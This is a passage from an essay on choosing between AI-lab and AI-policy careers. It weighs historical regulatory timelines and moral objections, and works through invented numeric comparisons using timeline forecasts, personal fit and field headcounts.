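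One critic of the nuclear comparison adds that governments can see a reactor and refuse to license it, while a dangerous AI project is much easier to hide. An inspector who visited the office, or even read the code, might not understand what the company had built. The critic also thinks AI could improve itself too quickly for regulators to act. The argument about secrecy is weaker for the largest projects, which need data centres too big to hide easily. The argument about speed is a serious problem for any plan that relies on society slowly changing its mind.

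The psychologist Geoffrey Miller is more optimistic about a backlash. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), he describes four ways in which moral stigma could slow AI:

- researchers leave for jobs that their friends and families respect
- investors avoid the companies
- suppliers, banks and law firms refuse to work with them
- governments find it easier to agree on laws

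Miller thinks job losses could provoke such a backlash within 5 to 20 years. The middle of that range is late 2035, and Kokotajlo's March forecast gives about a 72 percent chance that AI will have matched top experts by then. Miller was answering a question about AI by 2043, so his argument didn't need the backlash to come early. A commenter on *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* doubted that a backlash would work even with more time. The commenter thought the anger would probably follow misuse of weaker AI systems, and didn't expect it to produce measures that were drastic, well aimed and coordinated worldwide.

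Miller's own examples include a much faster case, human cloning. Scientists announced Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, and 19 European countries signed a ban on cloning humans the following January. But few people wanted to clone humans, and no large industry depended on doing so.

Germany's exit from nuclear power suggests that policy can change quickly after a long buildup of opposition. German campaigners had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, and an earlier government had already passed a law to phase it out. Within days of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the government took the country's oldest reactors offline, and by the end of June parliament had voted to close the rest. A backlash against AI could move that quickly after a shock, but only if enough people were already prepared to support it and the shock left time to act.

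### How long international agreements took

Solar power took even longer to change. If its price fell 400-fold between 1975 and 2023, it fell by about 12 percent a year. At that rate, the price halves in about five and a half years, which helps but doesn't make an expensive technology cheap. Someone who started a comparable effort for AI in January 2027 could not count on similar results by 2033.

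International action on climate was also slow. Governments held the first World Climate Conference in 1979, adopted a framework convention in 1992 and agreed on the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The protocol took effect in 2005, without the United States. The Paris Agreement took effect less than a year after countries adopted it in 2015, but it followed more than two decades of negotiations under the convention.

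The ozone agreements came faster. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985, countries signed the Vienna Convention, which contained no binding limits. Two months later, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

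If work on an AI agreement started in January 2027 and took as long, it would have these chances of being in time:

| Pace of the agreement | Takes effect | Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Ord, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol in force | October 2030 | about 57% | about 82% |
| First CFC warning to Montreal Protocol in force | July 2041 | under 24% | under 50% |
| First World Climate Conference to Kyoto Protocol in force | early 2053 | about 10% | under 50% |

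The fastest pace assumes that countries have already done work equivalent to the ten years of science and diplomacy before 1985. AI has had years of safety research and several international summits, but governments still disagree about how serious the danger is. The Vienna negotiators also had a narrower problem. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, publicly supported international limits in 1986, when it could see a market for substitutes.

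The Montreal Protocol also started modestly. The 1987 version required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and countries agreed to a full phase-out only later, as the evidence and the substitutes improved. This approach is sensible for a gradual problem, and it could also work for AI if the first agreement set up inspections and let governments tighten the limits quickly. But if the agreement was too weak to prevent an AI takeover in 2029, strengthening it in 2032 wouldn't undo the takeover.

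*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* expects AI to move faster than climate change, possibly much faster, and concludes that safety work must speed up or regulation must slow AI down. Yet it says there is time to prepare, because the most serious risks lie in the medium and long run. That was a common view in spring 2023. For someone who now expects AI research to be fully automated in 2027, gradually winning over public opinion, as the paper advises, would take too long to be the main plan.

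Other parts of the essay's advice need less time. The essay points out that organisations can build trust with lawmakers before anyone knows which policies they will propose. The US climate law of 2022 contained many provisions that experts had worked out fairly recently, but it drew on organisations that had existed for much longer. An AI policy group that lawmakers already trust can use that trust in 2027, while a new group would have a much harder time.

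### The moral objection to taking part

Someone who thinks it is wrong to help build dangerous AI can turn down a job offer the day they receive it. If their reason is that people shouldn't contribute to a serious wrong, it applies whether such AI arrives in 2028 or 2048, and whether or not anyone else follows their example.

The objection still depends on whether the work is wrong. The 80,000 Hours reviewer replied to the oil comparison that greenhouse gas emissions are broadly harmful, while it is much less clear whether progress in AI is good or bad overall. He also thought a careful AI company might greatly reduce existential risk, so he found it odd to rule out working at one. The reader answered that the companies should first have to show that anyone can control the AI they want to build.

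The reader's demand is more reasonable for a job making models more capable than for one protecting them from theft. An engineer who trains larger models is roughly like someone looking for new oil fields. A security engineer is closer to BP's environmental manager, whose work does some good directly but may also help the company keep operating. People can reasonably accept the security job and refuse the training job, though they should take into account the help that security work gives the company.

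An oil company does harm with what it sells today, whereas until recently an AI company contributed to catastrophic risk mainly by bringing a later danger closer. One commenter thought this gave AI companies a chance to change before the danger arrived, but that excuse weakens as the danger gets closer. An employee who plans to help build more capable systems for two years and object when they become dangerous has little room for error if the dangerous systems are two years away.

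A personal refusal can also help create a norm quickly if it concerns something narrow. In July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that societies have strong norms against things they are able to do. His example for AI was research that makes a model more capable but leaves people unable to read its reasoning, which he thought could be among the most harmful research ever done. Relatively few people have the skills and computing power to do such research at the frontier. If enough of them refused, they could establish a norm in months without first persuading the public to oppose AI.

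## Comparing two jobs and dividing people between them

Someone who could take either a lab job or a policy job in good conscience still has to work out which would do more good. The comparison requires a forecast, a lead time, a weight for each period and an allowance for harm. All figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose AI becomes transformative after 3, 8 or 15 years, and neither job does any good after that. The lab job produces one unit of good a year from the start. The policy job produces nothing for the first five years, because the person has to learn the work, win lawmakers' trust and wait for a law to take effect. From then on, it produces two units a year.

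| AI arrives after | Lab job | Policy job |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 0 |
| 8 years | 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 15 years | 15 | 2 × 10 = 20 |

An early forecast might give these dates probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, which is fairly close to Kokotajlo's March forecast. A late forecast might give them 20, 30 and 50 percent, which is closer to Ord's. Levin's multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3 then adjust for how much effort counts for each date.

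| Calculation | Lab job | Policy job |
|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 1.5 + 2.4 + 3.0 = 6.9 | 0 + 1.8 + 4.0 = 5.8 |
| Late forecast | 0.6 + 2.4 + 7.5 = 10.5 | 0 + 1.8 + 10.0 = 11.8 |
| Late forecast with Levin's multipliers | 1.8 + 2.4 + 2.5 = 6.7 | 0 + 1.8 + 3.3 = 5.1 |
| The same, with 30% off the lab job for harm | 0.7 × 6.7 = 4.7 | 5.1 |

The answer is different in each row of the table. The policy job catches up with the lab job only after ten years, so it is the better choice only if there is a good chance that AI arrives late. If the probability of the eight-year case stays at 30 percent, the two jobs tie when the probability of the three-year case is about 36 percent. Levin's multipliers favour the lab job because they give less weight to the 15-year case, the only one in which the policy job is better.

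The result in the last row depends on the allowance for harm. The policy job comes out ahead if harm cancels more than about 23 percent of the lab job's value. The allowance matters less to someone who combines the early forecast with Levin's multipliers, because the lab job then leads by 7.9 to 3.1, and harm would have to cancel about 60 percent of its value to produce a tie.

The lead time can matter just as much. If the policy job needed three years of preparation instead of five, it would score higher even on the early forecast, 7.8 to 6.9.

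The weakest assumption is that all value stops when AI arrives. Suppose the policy job keeps a quarter of its output for the ten years after that, because governments still function and need advice, while the lab job keeps none. The policy totals rise to 4, 11 and 25, and on the early forecast the policy job comes out ahead, 10.3 to 6.9. A lab job might also keep some of its value, so this isn't a general argument for policy. But someone who spends weeks refining a forecast should probably spend more than an hour thinking about what happens afterwards.

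### Personal fit

In the table of calculations, the better job leads by 9 to 31 percent, but differences between people can be much larger. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit as how well someone expects to perform compared with the typical person in the field. It multiplies the job's average impact by this fit to get the person's expected impact.

The guide cites a study of leaders in several fields, in which the top tenth of performers made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15 percent, so an average member of the top tenth contributed about 17 times as much as an average member of the bottom half. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* adds that strong performers are harder to replace, which widens the gap in impact.

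Some of the gap is luck, and much of the rest is hard to predict. According to the career guide, even the best selection method, a structured interview, has a correlation of only 0.42 with later performance. Suppose a candidate scores one standard deviation above average for policy work and one below for lab work, and the standard deviation of output in each job is half the average output. The candidate should then expect to produce about 21 percent (0.42 × 0.5) more than average in the policy job and 21 percent less in the lab job.

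That makes their fit for policy about 1.5 times their fit for the lab, which is enough to reverse the result in both rows where the lab job wins. It wouldn't overcome a lead of 7.9 to 3.1. The difference could be greater in research, where performance varies widely, but a candidate should doubt any self-assessment that puts them in the top tenth.

Trying the work is a better test of personal fit than introspection. The guide recommends starting with a few hours of reading and conversation, then doing a project of one to four weeks, and only then committing months or years. An engineer curious about policy could write a memo on a current bill and ask a legislative staffer to criticise it. A legislative aide could try to reproduce a small safety experiment. A four-week project takes up less than 3 percent of a three-year timeline, while a two-year degree takes up two thirds of it.

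Applying for both jobs is another useful test, because employers have seen many people succeed and fail at the work. But a rejection is only weak evidence, since even employers predict performance badly.

### Three people with the same forecast

People also differ in how soon they can start. For example, a senior engineer, a student and a legislative aide may be ready at different times even if they all accept the early forecast of 50, 30 and 20 percent.

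The engineer already knows how to secure large computer systems and would produce two units a year at a lab from the start, but would need the usual five years to become productive in policy work. The student graduates in two years and could then do the ordinary lab job, or could spend those two years studying policy and be productive in five. The aide already has lawmakers' trust and needs only one more year before producing two units a year in policy work, but would need two years of retraining for the ordinary lab job.

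| Person | Lab job | Policy job |
|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| Student | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Legislative aide | 4.9 | 11.8 |

The engineer should join the lab and the aide should stay in the legislature, and neither needs to settle the argument about timelines first. The student's choice is close. A lab job is attractive on short timelines because it does good immediately, but a student can't start immediately. However, if the degree doesn't help with policy work, the five years begin only at graduation, the policy figure falls to 3.8, and the lab job is the better choice.

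One first-year student has published a similar calculation, also with invented figures. Rushing into technical research would produce 5 units if AI came early and 2 if it came later. Staying at university and helping to build the field would produce nothing if AI came early and 50 units if it came later. The slower plan has the higher expected value unless the chance of early AI is above about 91 percent. That threshold depends mostly on the figure of 50 units, and it falls to about 62 percent if the figure is 10.

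*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* advises students to think mainly about how well they suit a particular doctorate. This is reasonable when the options are close, as they are for the student in the table. A student can also drop out of a doctorate more easily than join one at short notice, though dropping out may not help if the forecast shortens only when the AI arrives.

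### Moving from one path to the other

The choice need not be permanent. Frontier companies are among the best places to learn how AI works and where it is heading, according to 80,000 Hours, and a job at one is an impressive credential. A spring 2026 review of AI safety hiring found signs that governance organisations badly need people who combine technical understanding with knowledge of policy. A few years at a lab could provide that technical understanding.

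Suppose someone does the lab job for three years and then moves to policy. If lab experience cuts the preparation for policy work from five years to three, they produce 3, 7 and 21 units in the three cases. That gives 7.8 on the early forecast and 13.2 on the late one, better than staying in either job throughout. If preparation takes four years, the figures fall to 6.8 and 11.6, slightly below the best single job on each forecast. Switching therefore beats staying in one job only if three years at the lab shorten the preparation for policy work by more than about a year.

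Conflicts of interest could easily use up that saving. US law generally bars executive-branch officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances, so a former lab employee may have to sell their shares or stay out of the decisions they understand best. Ethics rules also usually keep new officials away from specific matters involving a former employer for a year. Someone planning this move should find out, before accepting shares, whether they could sell them.

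Confidentiality limits what former employees can bring to work on laws and norms. They can tell a lawmaker which kinds of safety test are practical, but usually can't reveal what a particular test found. They can still use their general knowledge of how companies train and check models, but mostly can't use what they know about one company's unreleased systems, which goes out of date quickly anyway.

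Moves between companies can be slow too. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing non-compete clauses that kept some researchers from joining rivals for 6 to 12 months. On a three-year timeline, a 12-month clause takes up a third of the remaining time. A safety researcher who counts on being able to leave one lab for a better one has reason to check their contract for such a clause.

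Many people have recently moved the other way. Celia Ford's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) lists economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and notes that Ball, the former White House adviser, joined OpenAI. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical US professor of economics, philosophy or political science. Ball also wanted to see the work from inside, because he expects decisions within the companies to matter more than most people realise.

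Someone who understands legislatures and joins an AI company may be able to tell it which commitments lawmakers would believe. But each such move leaves one fewer independent expert, and the prospect of a company job can influence people who never take one. A legislative aide who hopes to work at OpenAI one day has a reason to go easy on it now.

### How many people there are, and where they work

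*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. It lists their employers, which fall into these groups:

| Employer | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 20 |
| UK AI Security Institute, European AI Office and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 50 | 85 |
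| Non-profits, universities, other companies and other groups | about 460 | about 395 |
| Total | about 600 | about 500 |

By this count, the four companies employ only a tenth of the field. The figures are rough because *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work. It counted 30 technical staff at Google DeepMind, but one commenter thought the company's safety team had more than 40. Another thought the analysis had missed dozens of organisations.

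A broader count gives the companies a larger share. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The count included people working on mental health and ordinary security, and some people on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but wouldn't give their own figures.

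If the table used 373 instead of 110 for the number of safety workers at the companies, the companies' share would rise to about 27 percent. The share depends on who counts as a safety worker, but on either count most of the field works outside the companies.

The 2025 analysis estimated that the field's technical staff was growing by about 21 percent a year and its non-technical staff by 30 percent. If that continued, the field had roughly 1,400 people a year later, which fits Todd's range of 1,000 to 2,000. An earlier count found 400 people in 2022, but part of the apparent increase since then comes from including organisations that the earlier count missed. One commenter estimated that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 30 to 40 percent a year. If so, safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of the people working on AI.

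### Diminishing returns

Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the number of people working in an area does equal good. One more person in an area with n people then adds about V ÷ n, where V measures how much the area matters. On this assumption, people should be divided in proportion to V, which makes V ÷ n equal across areas. If it weren't equal, moving someone from an area where it is lower to one where it is higher would do more good.

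The 2025 count has 1.2 technical workers for every non-technical one, which is the right division if technical work matters 1.2 times as much. Few people could say confidently that it matters more or less than that. The division between companies and everyone else is easier to question. With 110 people inside the companies and 990 outside, it is right only if safety work inside matters a ninth as much as all the work outside. Using Glass.ai's figure, it would have to matter a bit over a third as much.

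Someone who thinks the companies' internal decisions matter more than that has a reason to want more safety staff at the companies, provided the companies would listen to them.

Diminishing returns also mean that people who agree about everything should still spread out. In the invented comparison, the lab job comes out ahead under the early forecast, 6.9 to 5.8. But once enough people have joined labs that the next one would produce 16 percent less there, that person would accomplish more in the policy job.

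A field can be short of particular kinds of people even when its total numbers are large. The 2026 hiring review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year, more than the whole field had employed the year before. It also found too few senior researchers to supervise them. One more junior researcher may therefore add little compared with an experienced manager who can supervise five. In governance, the review pointed to a need for experienced political operators, though it found very little public information about what governance employers wanted.

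### Hedging and betting

Ord describes hedging against early AI as putting somewhat more effort into preparing for short timelines than their probability alone would justify. Betting on early AI means acting as though it will happen and leaving little effort for the case where it doesn't.

Suppose 100 people share the late forecast of 20, 30 and 50 percent. If they divided themselves by probability alone, 20 would prepare for AI arriving in 3 years, 30 for 8 years and 50 for 15 years. Applying Levin's multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3 changes the split to about 56, 28 and 16. More than half would then prepare for a case they consider only 20 percent likely, but the group would still be hedging, since 44 people would prepare for later dates. The early share is probably too high, because Levin's multiplier of 3 already allows for how few people work on early AI, and dividing people this way partly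 counts that twice.

Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging, but he says he doesn't know what the whole field is doing. Counts by employer don't help much, because a governance researcher could be writing for 2028 or for 2040. Nobody seems to have counted how many are doing each.

One respondent to Ord's essay argued that most people should still focus on short timelines, because work aimed at early AI usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI tends to be less useful if it comes early. Another respondent doubted that the field was hedging well. They thought too few people were trying to delay AI, and that researchers working on problems other than alignment rarely asked how those problems could be solved on a short timeline. If so, moving more people to "short-timeline work" would help less than asking the people already doing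 it how their results would be used in time.

One person doesn't have to plan for every plausible AI timeline. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends that people specialise so that the field as a whole covers them all. Someone who can achieve something now should continue, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. An employee who splits the week between model audits and a ten-year treaty project may do neither well.

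Ord also warns against choosing whichever plan would cause the least regret. A person who spends three years preparing for policy work and then sees AI arrive will feel foolish. On the late forecast, AI had a 20 percent chance of arriving that soon, and the policy job was still the better choice before the multipliers were applied.

### When to reconsider

A person can prepare for later reviews by writing down the forecast, lead time and view of the employer that their choice depends on, and what value of each would change that choice. In the invented example, someone with the late forecast would write that the policy job becomes the worse choice if the chance of AI within three years rises from 20 to about 36 percent while the chance of eight years stays the same. News that raises the estimate only to 25 percent would then not be a reason to resign.

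| What to review | Events that should change it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A new measurement of how much AI speeds up research; a milestone that arrives early or fails to arrive; an enforceable agreement to slow down | Every three months |
| Lead time | A bill that gains or loses a sponsor; an election; a veto or postponement; the opening of a policy window | Every six months, and after any of these events |
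| Employer | A change in who can delay a release; the loss of promised access or computing power; the departure of safety staff | Every three months |

Reviewing the forecast every three months is sensible because the AI Futures Project updates its own about that often, and METR's study showed how far many forecasters' estimates can move in one month. Checking every day would mostly add anxiety. A new model's benchmark scores are rarely enough to change a career plan, unless the forecaster said beforehand which score would matter.

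A small error in the lead time can change which job comes out ahead. If the policy job took six years to produce anything instead of five, its total on the late forecast would fall from 11.8 to 10.2, below the lab job's 10.5. So a legislative adviser who is a year into the job and still expects to need five more years should redo the comparison.

Departures need more interpretation. In February 2026, several safety researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Mint. A colleague who reads such a note should find out whether the same pressure affects their own team and whether anyone with the same authority has replaced the person who left. Safety staff also have reason to think better of a company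 that cancels a profitable release because of their findings.

Each review should compare only what the two jobs would achieve from that day on. Suppose someone chose policy under the late forecast, and two years later new evidence moves them to the early one, which again puts AI 3, 8 or 15 years away. The early forecast would have favoured the lab at the start, but the policy job now needs only three more years of preparation, so it leads by 7.8 to 6.9 and they should stay in policy.
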